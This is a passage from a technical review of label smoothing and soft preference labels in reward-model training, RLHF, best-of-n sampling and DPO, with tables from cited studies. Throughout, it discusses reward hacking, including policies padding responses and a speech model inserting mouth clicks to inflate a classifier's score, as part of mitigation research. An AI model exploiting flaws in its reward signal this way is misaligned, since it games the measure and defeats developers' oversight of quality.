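where P_error is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. Take two predictions that a network makes with the same confidence, among 1,000 classes and with α = 0.1. If one is wrong 10% of the time and the other 60%, the pushes are 0.09 and 0.04. Training lowers the score of the reliable prediction more, so the unreliable one ends up looking relatively more certain.

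For a preference pair, the same calculation gives a push of ε · (1 − 2·P_error) against the predicted winner's margin. With ε = 0.1, the push is 0.08 for the prediction that is wrong 10% of the time and −0.02 for the one that is wrong 60% of the time. The negative push slightly widens the margin.

Xia and colleagues also tested smoothing on three tasks with two outcomes, using data on film reviews, bank marketing and online shopping. Smoothing made confidence a worse guide to errors in all three. The effect was weaker on the marketing and shopping data, where the models made so few errors that the estimates are noisy. They used heavy smoothing, with α = 0.6, or ε = 0.3. These tasks use the same loss as preference pairs, so the problem probably extends to reward models, but its size at ε = 0.1 or less is uncertain.

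These findings are compatible with better calibration. Zhou and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and found that smoothing reduced the ECE from 0.260 to 0.158, while the error rate stayed at about 36%. ECE depends only on averages, so it can improve while the ordering of individual predictions gets worse.

For image classifiers, Xia and colleagues recommend logit normalization, which requires no retraining. It subtracts the average from a prediction's scores, divides them by a measure of their overall size, and uses the largest result as the confidence. In networks trained with label smoothing, wrong predictions tend to have higher top scores than right ones with the same probability, so the division lowers the confidence of wrong predictions more. The method recovered most of the lost performance and had little effect on networks trained with hard labels.

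Logit normalization cannot repair a preference model because it gives every pair the same confidence. Subtracting the average turns the two scores in a pair into d/2 and −d/2, where d is the difference between them, and dividing by their overall size then removes the magnitude of d. Developers would have to limit the damage during training, for instance by smoothing less.

### Penalties for uncertain rewards

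The ranking of uncertainty also matters for one of the defences against reward hacking. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, list uncertainty penalties among the main existing remedies. In a simple version, developers subtract a multiple of the estimated uncertainty u from each reward before using it to train the policy:

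adjusted reward = r − λ·u

Penalizing uncertainty works only if overrated responses have higher uncertainty. Suppose a good response has a reward of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 0.5, while a bad one has an inflated reward of 2.5 and an uncertainty of 1.5. With λ = 1, the adjusted rewards are 1.5 and 1.0, so the policy learns to prefer the good response. If smoothing moved the uncertainties to 0.9 and 1.1, the adjusted rewards would be 1.1 and 1.4, and the policy would learn to prefer the bad one. The average uncertainty is 1.0 in both cases, so checking the average would not reveal the problem.

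How likely this is depends on where u comes from. If a developer compares each response with a fixed reference response and treats a preference probability near 50% as uncertain, Xia and colleagues' mechanism would apply directly. Developers also commonly train several reward models and measure how much they disagree, but Xia and colleagues did not study this approach. Smoothing might reduce that disagreement by giving all the models the same finite target margins. It is unknown whether the reduction would be largest for overrated responses.

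### Features that transfer poorly

A network's last hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, from which the output layer computes the scores. Zhou and colleagues measured how much these features varied among ImageNet pictures of the same class. They then tested how useful the features were for a new task by freezing a ResNet-50 and training only a new output layer to classify CIFAR-10 images. The last row of the table is for a logit penalty, an older method that shrinks all of a network's scores.

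| Original training | Variation within classes | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.331 | 81.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.254 | 74.6% |
| MaxSup | 0.300 | 81.0% |
| Logit penalty | 0.314 | 72.4% |

Smoothing removed almost a quarter of the variation and lowered accuracy on the new task by 6.8 points. Much of that drop came from poor tuning of the new output layer. When Zhou and colleagues searched a wider range of settings for that layer, accuracy was 91.7% after hard labels, 90.1% after smoothing and 91.0% after MaxSup. Smoothing still lowered accuracy on some other datasets, from 91.0% to 84.8% on flowers and from 70.2% to 64.5% on birds. MaxSup avoided only about half to two thirds of these losses.

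Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the lost variation, but the logit penalty preserved more variation than MaxSup and still had the worst transfer accuracy of all. The kind of variation preserved seems to matter more than the amount.

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) had already linked smoothing to tighter clusters and worse transfer in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They also tested networks on unfamiliar images from the classes they were trained on, and found that the choice of loss mattered much less there than in transfer to new tasks. The test on unfamiliar images is the closer analogy to reward hacking, because a reward model keeps its task and output layer during policy tuning and only the responses become unfamiliar. Poor transfer would matter more if developers reused the features for another task, such as detecting false statements.

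Neural collapse is the extreme form of this compression. When training continues long after a classifier gets nearly all its training examples right, the features of each class shrink towards a single point, and these points spread evenly apart. Zhou and colleagues cite work suggesting that smoothing pushes networks towards neural collapse.

Preference training has no direct equivalent, because a response does not belong to a fixed class. It can win one comparison and lose the next. A standard reward model computes the reward from the features h as w·h + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, so the margin between winner and loser is

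d = w · (h_w − h_l)

With ε = 0.1, a perfect fit would require this product to equal 2.20 for every smoothed pair. That restricts the features only along the direction of w. A reward model trained for one pass over disputed comparisons is also far from a perfect fit. Complete neural collapse is therefore unlikely, although smoothing could still compress the features somewhat.

### The hidden states of reward models

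*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) splits a reward model's excess loss, the amount above that of an ideal predictor of preferences, into two parts. Compression could increase one of them, embedding loss, which arises when the features merge responses that judges can tell apart. Two responses with identical features must get identical rewards, so softer labels cannot remove this loss. If 90% of judges prefer a correct proof to one with a missing step, and the features merge the two, the loss on that pair cannot fall below 0.69, whereas an ideal predictor would reach 0.33.

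The other part, agreement cost, arises when preferences form a cycle, with most judges preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of rewards can fit such a cycle. More detailed features reduce the embedding loss but can expose more of these cycles.

Training with hard labels seems to cause a different problem from collapse. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) conclude that over-optimization comes mainly from too much variation in the norms (lengths) of the hidden-state vectors. Longer vectors allow more extreme rewards. Their remedy is BSR, the penalty on a batch's average reward. Label smoothing might also help, since its finite target margin reduces the pressure to produce extreme rewards. This is an inference, and the benefit would probably be modest after one training pass.

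Controlling the size of features or rewards did not improve accuracy in *When Distance Distracts*. A reward model based on Gemma 2B averaged 72.25% on RewardBench with the standard loss, 72.23% with BSR, and 72.25% with layer normalization, which puts all feature vectors on a similar scale. This does not refute Hong and colleagues, because a method can reduce over-optimization without raising accuracy on a fixed benchmark.

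*When Distance Distracts* concerns the distance between the features of the winner and the loser. The gradient for the output weights w is exactly

(σ(d) − 1) · (h_w − h_l)

so the size of each update is the prediction error multiplied by the distance. Suppose a reward model misorders two pairs equally badly. In one, a refusal competes with a harmful answer, and in the other, two programs differ by a single bug. The programs have similar features, so their pair produces a much smaller update, although the bug may be exactly what the reward model needs to learn. NormBT corrects for this by dividing each pair's loss by the distance.

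Smoothing makes the first factor smaller on every pair whose margin is below the target. If it also moved the features of winners and losers closer together, pairs with subtle differences would have even less influence on training. The table gives the accuracy of the Gemma 2B reward model after training on 80,000 comparisons.

| Loss | RewardBench average | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 72.25% | 75.41% |
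| Bradley-Terry with smoothing | 69.95% | 72.28% |
| NormBT | 73.57% | 80.71% |
| NormBT with smoothing | 73.46% | 80.96% |

Smoothing lowered accuracy by 2.3 points under the standard loss and by almost nothing under NormBT. This supports the idea that smoothing hurts accuracy by weakening updates on similar pairs, which are most common among the reasoning questions. Results from a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B fit this idea less well. Smoothing lowered its average accuracy from 75.24% to 74.39% but raised its accuracy on reasoning questions from 71.70% to 72.52%.

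Smoothing does not always reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues found a gain of 1.5 points on RewardBench, while Duan and colleagues found mixed results. Duan and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons and also tested InfoRM, a method that limits how much information the features can carry so that they keep mainly what predicts preferences. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench.

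| Reward model and training comparisons | Hard labels | Smoothing | InfoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.5% | 61.1% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2% | 70.6% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 75.7% | 76.6% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 77.5% | 79.2% | 80.7% |

Smoothing helped in three of the four cases. On HHH Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it reduced accuracy in all four cases, by 1.0 to 2.7 points.

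InfoRM beat smoothing in every row by discarding information. Duan and colleagues' own method similarly builds each reward from a small number of non-negative factors and drives the weights of unhelpful ones towards zero. They tested it on pairs whose worse response was longer and better formatted. The correlation between reward and length was 0.49 for a standard reward model and 0.12 for theirs.

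Compression therefore makes a reward model harder to exploit when it removes information about length and formatting, but easier to exploit when it removes the information needed to distinguish a correct answer from a subtly wrong one. InfoRM and the method of Duan and colleagues are designed to remove misleading features. Constant smoothing does not target those features, so any information it removes could be misleading or useful.

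No direct evidence shows whether smoothing evens out the lengths of feature vectors, moves winners closer to losers or removes information about correctness. Lin and colleagues, Duan and colleagues and *When Distance Distracts* all trained reward models with smoothed labels, but they compared the models' rewards and accuracy, not their hidden states. Researchers could find out by training one reward model with hard labels and another with smoothed labels, freezing both, and fitting new output layers to predict factual errors and response length. If smoothing made errors harder to predict but left length as easy as before, the collapse would be harmful.

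## How a softened reward model affects reinforcement learning

Label smoothing may change a reward model's features, but it affects the policy only through the model's scores. It can improve on a larger KL penalty only by changing those scores relative to one another. Three studies have tuned policies on reward models trained with softened labels. Only one isolated the effect of smoothing, and it found a modest benefit that is hard to interpret.

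### Reward scale and the KL penalty

Suppose smoothing multiplied every reward by the same constant c. Tuning would then maximize

average c·r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = c · [average r(x, y) − (β/c) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

The c in front of the bracket doesn't affect which policy is best, so the result is the policy that the original rewards would produce with a penalty weight of β/c. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the smoothed reward model's margins were on average 83% as large as the hard-label model's. If the only difference were scale, this would have the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to about 0.12.

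Researchers often compare methods by plotting true reward against KL divergence, with one point for each β. Rescaling the rewards moves each point along the curve without changing the curve. A comparison at a single β can therefore make smoothing look like a remedy when the policy has only stopped earlier on the same curve, which is why Lin and colleagues' rescaled control matters.

Real smoothing shrinks large margins more than small ones, which can move the curve. Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The starting policy produces A and B 49.5% of the time each, and C 1%. Many comparisons establish that A is better than B. C appears in only one comparison, which mistakenly labels it better than B, and hard-label training stops when C's learned reward exceeds B's by 6. The table shows the learned rewards and the highest average true reward that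 any β can achieve.

| | A | B | C | Best average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | – | – | 0.485 |
| Hard labels | 1.00 | 0 | 6.00 | 0.504 (β about 5) |
| Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0 | 2.20 | 0.594 (β about 1) |

Under hard labels, C's lead over B is six times A's lead over B. Smoothing reduces this ratio to less than three, so the policy can learn to prefer A before C dominates its outputs. Rescaling the rewards could not produce this improvement because it would leave the ratio unchanged. But C still has the highest reward, and with a small enough β, a policy trained with either reward model would produce it almost every time. The benefit also depends on C being rare and on the training data including the comparison that C mistakenly won, so that smoothing can limit the margin.

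### Best-of-n sampling and standardized rewards

Best-of-n sampling would give the same results with either reward model in the table, because it uses only the order of the scores. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, note that best-of-n remains optimal with any proxy that is a strictly increasing function of the true reward, however much that function stretches or compresses the scores. The KL divergence from the starting policy is also about log n − (n − 1)/n for any reward model without ties. If a smoothed reward model gives better results at the same n, it must therefore rank responses better.

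Some reinforcement learning methods cancel the scale as well. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and replaces each reward with an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves every advantage unchanged. In a group of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal, so smoothing matters only if it reverses the order of the two rewards.

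In larger groups, the relative spacing of the rewards matters too. If a group consists of A, B and C from the example, their advantages are −0.51, −0.89 and 1.40 under hard labels, and −0.23, −1.09 and 1.33 under smoothing. Smoothing makes A's advantage less negative, but the update still pushes the policy towards C and away from A.

PPO implementations often standardize rewards over many prompts instead. This cancels an overall change of scale but keeps the differences in spread between prompts, so a prompt whose responses get widely different rewards still has more influence than one whose responses get nearly equal rewards.

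### Responses outside the training pairs

With ε = 0.1, the optimal margin for a single unanimous comparison is 2.20. This limit applies only to pairs that judges compared directly. If ten responses form a chain in which each unanimously beats the next, the nine margins add up to a gap of 19.8 between the first response and the last.

A policy can gain much more reward by exaggerating a feature that the reward model favors. Suppose the winner in each training pair is 100 words longer than the loser, and the reward model's whole margin of 2.20 comes from length. Each word is then worth 0.022 points, and a response with 1,000 extra words gains 22 points. With a hard-label margin of 6, the same response would gain 60, but every other difference in length would grow by the same factor, so smoothing has only changed the scale. To discourage padding, smoothing would have to lower the value of length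 relative to that of a correct answer, but the penalty ε·d does not depend on which feature produced the margin.

The loss also does not constrain the overall level of the rewards, so small margins between responses do not guarantee small rewards. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, observed that longer training inflated a reward model's scores while the gap between preferred and rejected responses hardly changed. If the scores of all responses to a prompt rise equally, the optimal policy stays the same.

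### The cost of flat rewards

Shrinking reward differences can also slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which measures how widely the rewards spread when the policy samples responses to one prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

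where the variance is that of the starting policy's responses. Making the variance a thousand times smaller raises this minimum tenfold. The update compares sampled responses by their rewards, so when the rewards are nearly equal, the gradient almost vanishes. The proof also shows that the gradient cannot recover quickly. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

The result holds no matter how accurately the reward model ranks responses. In a simplified setting where the policy has a separate parameter for each response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with a very inaccurate one can be fast.

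They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They also flattened the true reward by multiplying it by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt. They then put all the rewards on a common overall scale. The table shows four of the seven reward functions.

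| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, flattened on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |

The flattened reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. Across the five proxies and the flattened reward, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the inclusion of the deliberately flattened reward, and six cases is a small sample. The advantage of high variance was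 temporary. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

Constant smoothing at ε = 0.1 probably slows reinforcement learning only slightly. Multiplying all rewards by 0.83 would raise the theoretical minimum time by only 13%, and standardizing the rewards would remove that increase. Smoothing shrinks a 95% preference more than a 55% one, but nowhere near a thousandfold. An ε close to 0.5 would slow learning more, because it flattens every margin towards zero.

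Slower training doesn't protect against hacking either. The theorem applies to any reward function, including the true reward with its sign reversed, so flat rewards delay both gains and losses in quality. Developers can get the same effect by stopping training early.

How much flattening the rewards hurts training also depends on the method. Razin and colleagues trained their policy with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with those of other samples but does not divide by the spread of the rewards. GRPO does, so by its formula it would largely undo the flattening. Flattening does not affect best-of-n sampling.

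### Policies trained on smoothed reward models

Most reward models have no regularization beyond the standard loss, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), so few tests of smoothing go as far as tuning a policy. An early one is *Secrets of RLHF Part II*, which softened only the labels that looked wrong. The researchers trained ten reward models on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and averaged each pair's margin over the ten. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning the models tended to favour the rejected response despite training on the opposite label. Many of these labels were probably wrong. GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of the labels on the 500 validation pairs with the lowest averages, but with 96% on the 500 pairs with the highest.

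They then trained reward models that treated the doubtful pairs differently. One version softened the labels of pairs with negative averages and added an adaptive margin, which requires a wider gap between responses when the estimated preference is stronger. Another used only the margin, and two more reversed doubtful labels instead of softening them.

The researchers used each reward model to tune a policy based on Llama 2 7B, using PPO without a KL penalty. KL divergence rose sharply late in training and fluctuated under the standard reward model and the version with only the margin. It rose steadily under the reward models trained with the doubtful labels softened or reversed. GPT-4 judged the responses to 100 ordinary prompts and 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. All four modified reward models led to clearly better responses than the standard one on the harmful prompts, with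 a smaller improvement on the ordinary ones.

Softening therefore seems to have steadied training, since the margin alone did not. But reversing the labels worked as well, so the benefit may come from identifying bad labels and not from softness. The gains in judged quality can't be attributed to softening alone, because the version with only the margin improved too. There is also no plot of quality against KL divergence, which would show whether softening improved the trade-off or only made the policy change more slowly. Soft labels without the margin were tested only for reward-model accuracy. They helped on the pairs with the strongest preferences, where they kept the training loss from falling to almost zero, and made almost no difference on near ties.

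*GRAM* makes a cleaner comparison. It tunes Llama 3.1 8B with PPO against several generative reward models and uses GPT-4 to compare the tuned models' answers with reference answers. The second column of figures corrects for GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

| Reward model used in PPO | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 4.56% | 3.08% |
| Generative, hard labels | 6.75% | 5.80% |
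| Generative, label smoothing | 8.82% | 7.94% |
| Full GRAM | 12.63% | 11.12% |

Smoothing is the only listed difference between the two middle reward models, and it raised the win rate by about two percentage points. The table gives no margins of error. Full GRAM is also first trained on response pairs without preference labels, so its larger gain can't be attributed to smoothing alone.

However, the smoothed baseline probably did not use soft preference labels in the usual sense. Its accuracy figures for the 3-billion-parameter models are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for "vanilla" label smoothing, as distinct from the two-way version it derives. Vanilla smoothing normally spreads ε over the whole vocabulary. With about 128,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, the letter for the losing response would get a target probability of less than one in a million, and the optimal margin between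 the two letters would be about 14, not 2.20. If the 8-billion-parameter model used in PPO had the same kind of smoothing, the experiment provides little evidence about capping preference margins.

A second complication is scale. The GRAM experiments standardized the rewards during PPO, which rules out simple rescaling as an explanation for the results. But a generative reward model's reward is the probability that a response beats a reference answer. Margins of 3 and 6 correspond to probabilities of 0.953 and 0.998, which are hard to tell apart. Halving the margins changes the probabilities to 0.818 and 0.953. Shrinking the margins can therefore make the reward more informative about good responses. Temperature scaling of a hard-label model would do the same, but the experiments did not include this control.

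The GRAM paper also trained an "oracle" reward model on other data as a stand-in for true quality, and used it to track over-optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the baselines' oracle scores began to fall once the KL divergence passed 3, or roughly 54 samples, while full GRAM showed no such decline up to 244 samples. Best-of-n results depend only on how the reward model ranks the samples, so GRAM must have ranked them better. The comparison did not include GRAM without smoothing, so it is unknown how much smoothing contributed.

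The third study, *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), trained a text-to-speech model to sound emotional, using an emotion classifier as the reward model. With an ordinary classifier, the policy learned to insert mouth clicks and harsh consonants that raised its score. To regularize the classifier, the researchers then fine-tuned it using emotion labels smoothed with a factor of 0.1, recordings mixed together, and small perturbations designed to mislead it. Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated the resulting speech from 1 to 5.

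| Policy | Emotional expression | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Supervised tuning | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| Ordinary reward model | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| Regularized reward model | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

Human ratings, the best measure of true quality in any of the three studies, favour the regularized reward model. But the intervals for naturalness overlap slightly, and no policy was trained with label smoothing alone. Smoothing has separate results only for the classifier, where it raised accuracy from 64.4% to 72.8% on one dataset and by less than a percentage point on two others. Mixing recordings raised accuracy more on all three. The smoothed labels were emotion categories, so the result applies to preference pairs only by analogy.

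### Squashing the reward during training

Developers can leave the reward model alone and soften its output instead. Preference As Reward (PAR), the method that Fu and colleagues propose, compares the policy's response y with a reference response sampled from the starting policy:

reward for training = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

This is the Bradley-Terry probability that y beats the reference. By default, PAR averages it over ten references, although using one worked about as well. The table shows how quickly the incentive to raise the score fades.

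| Lead over the reference | Training reward | Gain per extra point of lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Unlike a soft label, the sigmoid caps the reward of every response, including those that no judge has seen. The response with 1,000 extra words would get almost no more reward than one with a few hundred extra. But the sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so best-of-n sampling would still choose an overrated response.

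Fu and colleagues tuned Gemma 2 2B with PPO and used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the tuned model's responses with those of the starting policy. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The best checkpoint is the saved version of the policy that did best on separate test prompts.

| Method | After one full pass | Best checkpoint |
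|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| L2 penalty in reward-model training | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR prevented a complete collapse but did not produce a better policy than standard PPO stopped at the right time. It is still useful because developers cannot always tell when to stop. Over two passes, PAR kept its win rate, while rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1 no longer prevented a decline. Fu and colleagues concede that hacking is unavoidable if training goes on long enough. This fits the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective, in which a reward advantage of 0.5 would multiply a response's odds by e^100 at their penalty weight of 0.005. Capping the reward therefore works mostly by slowing the policy's changes.

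The collapse may also be due as much to PPO as to the reward model. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. Under GRPO, which has no critic, Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking even with unbounded rewards, and PAR was only slightly better than the standard version. They prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of the returns the critic predicts to at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards, but their experiments used γ = 1, which makes this limit infinite.

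Reward hacking occurred at both extremes of softness. Standard PPO, which had no bound on the reward, started hacking when the reward model's score passed about 6. Fu and colleagues also tried a sigmoid that starts almost flat. When a response's score equals the reference score, this sigmoid rises by about 0.0004 per point, compared with 0.25 for PAR. The policy had lower win rates early on and still hacked the reward later. Applying a sigmoid to the raw score, without subtracting the reference score, also did worse, because the steep part of the curve then falls at an arbitrary place.

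### Soft best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling has a soft version that does not always take the top score. It draws n responses from the starting policy and picks response i with probability

exp(k·rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(k·rⱼ)

The sharpness k plays the role of 1/β. At k = 0 the choice is random, which reproduces the starting policy, and as k grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Multiplying all rewards by c has the same effect as multiplying k by c, so the reward scale matters again, but developers can compensate for it by adjusting k directly.

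Aminian and colleagues analyse this method with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. When selection uses the true reward, they prove that the KL divergence from the starting policy is at most

log( n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−k)) )

As n grows, this limit approaches k, while the KL divergence of ordinary best-of-n keeps growing with log n. Since the formula depends only on the rewards' range, it should also hold for a flawed proxy. A fixed k therefore limits how far extra samples can push the policy towards the reward model's errors.

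Their bounds on lost true reward favour ordinary best-of-n when the proxy is accurate, and can favour an intermediate k when it is not. They tested this with a 1-billion-parameter model on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with another language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n became less harmless at large n, and softer selection reduced the damage. The differences were small, however, with harmlessness scores staying between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. With a strong reward model, scores reached about 0.85.

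Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, give more detailed numbers for robot control. Their policy proposes several short sequences of movements, a simulator predicts the result of each, and the system carries out the one with the best predicted score for safety and progress. They added known errors to the simulator and left the environment unchanged. In a test with noise in the predicted positions of objects, they rejected every action predicted to be unsafe. The system still chose unsafe actions that the simulator had predicted to be safe, in 95 decisions when there were 5 candidates and in 161 when there were 75.

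They then compared several values of k on 60 tasks with 75 candidates, after adjusting for the spread of the scores. The table shows how often the robot completed its task without breaking a safety rule. Without selection, it did so 43.8% of the time.

| Error in the simulator | Always take the top score | Best soft setting |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% (k = 16) |
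| Robot arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% (k = 8) |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% (k = 2) |

Very soft selection, with k = 0.5, lost most of the gain under the two arm errors because it ignored useful differences between scores. No value of k was best for every kind of error, so a developer who does not know how the scores are wrong cannot choose the best value in advance. The table also makes soft selection look better than it is, because each row shows the best of four settings. With 600 episodes per setting, differences of about four points could be due to chance.

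The gain may not come only from avoiding the simulator's errors. Even with a perfect simulator, always taking the top score led to safe completion only 49.8% of the time, less than soft selection achieved with either arm error. The score covers only the next five steps of movement, so even a correct score may not reliably predict whether the task will be finished, and choosing less greedily could help for that reason alone.

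## Soft labels in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model, so a softened label acts directly on the policy's probabilities. The standard softened version, conservative DPO (cDPO), limits how much training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, but it does not determine either probability on its own. In the main experiments with graded labels, models trained with cDPO predicted preferences better than those trained with ordinary DPO, but an AI judge rated their responses worse.

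### Where each loss stops pushing

Write g for the gap between the two responses' log-probability ratios:

g = log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]

The gap g starts at zero and is measured in nats. Each nat multiplies the odds of the winner against the loser by e, or about 2.7. The implicit reward margin d is β·g. Let p be the soft label, which is 1 − ε under constant smoothing.

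Each loss in the table below raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l) in proportion to a weight, which the table lists without constant factors. The last column gives the gap at which the weight reaches zero when β = 0.1 and p = 0.9.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Weight | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βg) | 1 − σ(βg) | None |
| cDPO | −p·log σ(βg) − (1 − p)·log σ(−βg) | p − σ(βg) | 22 nats |
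| IPO | (g − 1/(2β))² | 1/(2β) − g | 5 nats |
| Soft IPO | (g − (2p − 1)/(2β))² | (2p − 1)/(2β) − g | 4 nats |
| Geometric DPO | −log σ((2p − 1)βg) | (2p − 1)·(1 − σ((2p − 1)βg)) | None |

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed cDPO in a 2023 note. It applies the soft-label loss from earlier sections to DPO's implicit reward instead of a reward model. The loss is lowest when the predicted preference equals the label, which at β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1 means a log-ratio gap of (log 9)/0.1, or about 22 nats. This gap is finite but still very large, corresponding to the factor of 3.5 billion in the odds given earlier.

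IPO has a finite target even with hard labels. It maximizes the probability of winning a comparison instead of a Bradley-Terry reward, and this leads to a squared loss. Constant smoothing adds nothing to IPO that β cannot already do. With a = 1/(2β), the smoothed loss is

(1 − ε)(g − a)² + ε(g + a)² = (g − (1 − 2ε)a)² + constant

so smoothing with ε = 0.1 has exactly the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to 0.125.

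*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta et al., 2024) introduces geometric DPO, which replaces the winner's probability with the weighted geometric average π(y_w)^p · π(y_l)^(1 − p), where p is the soft label, and the loser's with π(y_w)^(1 − p) · π(y_l)^p. The loss then simplifies to ordinary DPO with β multiplied by 2p − 1 for each pair. A tie (p = 0.5) therefore has no effect on training, and a label of 0.9 multiplies β by 0.8. If every pair has the same label, geometric DPO is just DPO with a smaller β, so it offers something new only when labels vary between pairs.

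Geometric DPO and cDPO start with the same weight, p − 0.5, but then diverge. The table compares them at β = 0.1.

| Gap | DPO | cDPO, p = 0.95 | Geometric, p = 0.95 | cDPO, p = 0.55 | Geometric, p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20 nats | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 | −0.33 | 0.05 |
| 40 nats | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.43 | 0.04 |

For a near tie, cDPO stops widening the margin at 2 nats and strongly pushes any wider margin back down. If what the policy learns from clear pairs also widens the margin on near ties, much of cDPO's training goes to reversing this. Furuta and colleagues consider these updates unnecessary because either response to a near tie is acceptable. Geometric DPO gives near ties little weight, but it has no finite stopping point for any label above 0.5, so it slows the growth of margins without limiting it.

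### Likelihood displacement

A gap of 22 nats can arise, for example, when the preferred response's log-probability rises by 2 and the rejected response's falls by 20, or when the two fall by 30 and 52. All the losses above have the same value in both cases. In the second case, the preferred response becomes less likely, which is known as likelihood displacement. The probability lost by both responses goes to other responses, including ones that no judge has seen.

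Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the problem to the loss itself. They split the DPO loss into a term that depends on the preferences and a regularizer that does not. Applying the same split to a single pair with a soft label gives

−½ log[σ(d)·σ(−d)] − (½ − ε)·d

The first term, the regularizer, pulls the margin towards zero, and the second widens it. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduces the coefficient of the second term from 0.5 to 0.4 and does not change the regularizer. Both terms depend only on the margin, so the loss does not specify how probable the winner should be, whatever the value of ε.

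Guo, Li and Chen prove that if developers could compute the regularizer over all possible responses, every unlabelled response would have the same ratio of trained to starting probability, with winners above that ratio and losers below it. DPO loses this guarantee because it computes the regularizer only on the labelled pairs. Their method, PRO, approximates the full regularizer by treating all unlabelled responses as one response with the probability left over from the labelled ones. It performed as well as DPO or better in their tests.

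Some displacement may be useful. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and found that the likelihood of preferred responses fell substantially even as the policy got better at ranking the pairs. They then compared checkpoints from runs with different settings. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 improved during the first part of the fall and declined later. A method that prevented any fall produced worse models than plain DPO. They therefore add a penalty that applies only once the fall exceeds a budget δ:

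λ · max(0, log[π_ref(y_w | x)/π(y_w | x)] − δ)

Furuta and colleagues also found that DPO lowered the probabilities of both responses, and that cDPO lowered them less. Softer labels can thus reduce displacement indirectly, because a smaller gap between the two responses requires less movement. But the reduction depends on how the network reaches that gap, whereas a budget like the one above directly limits how far the probabilities fall.

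### Smoothing and noise correction

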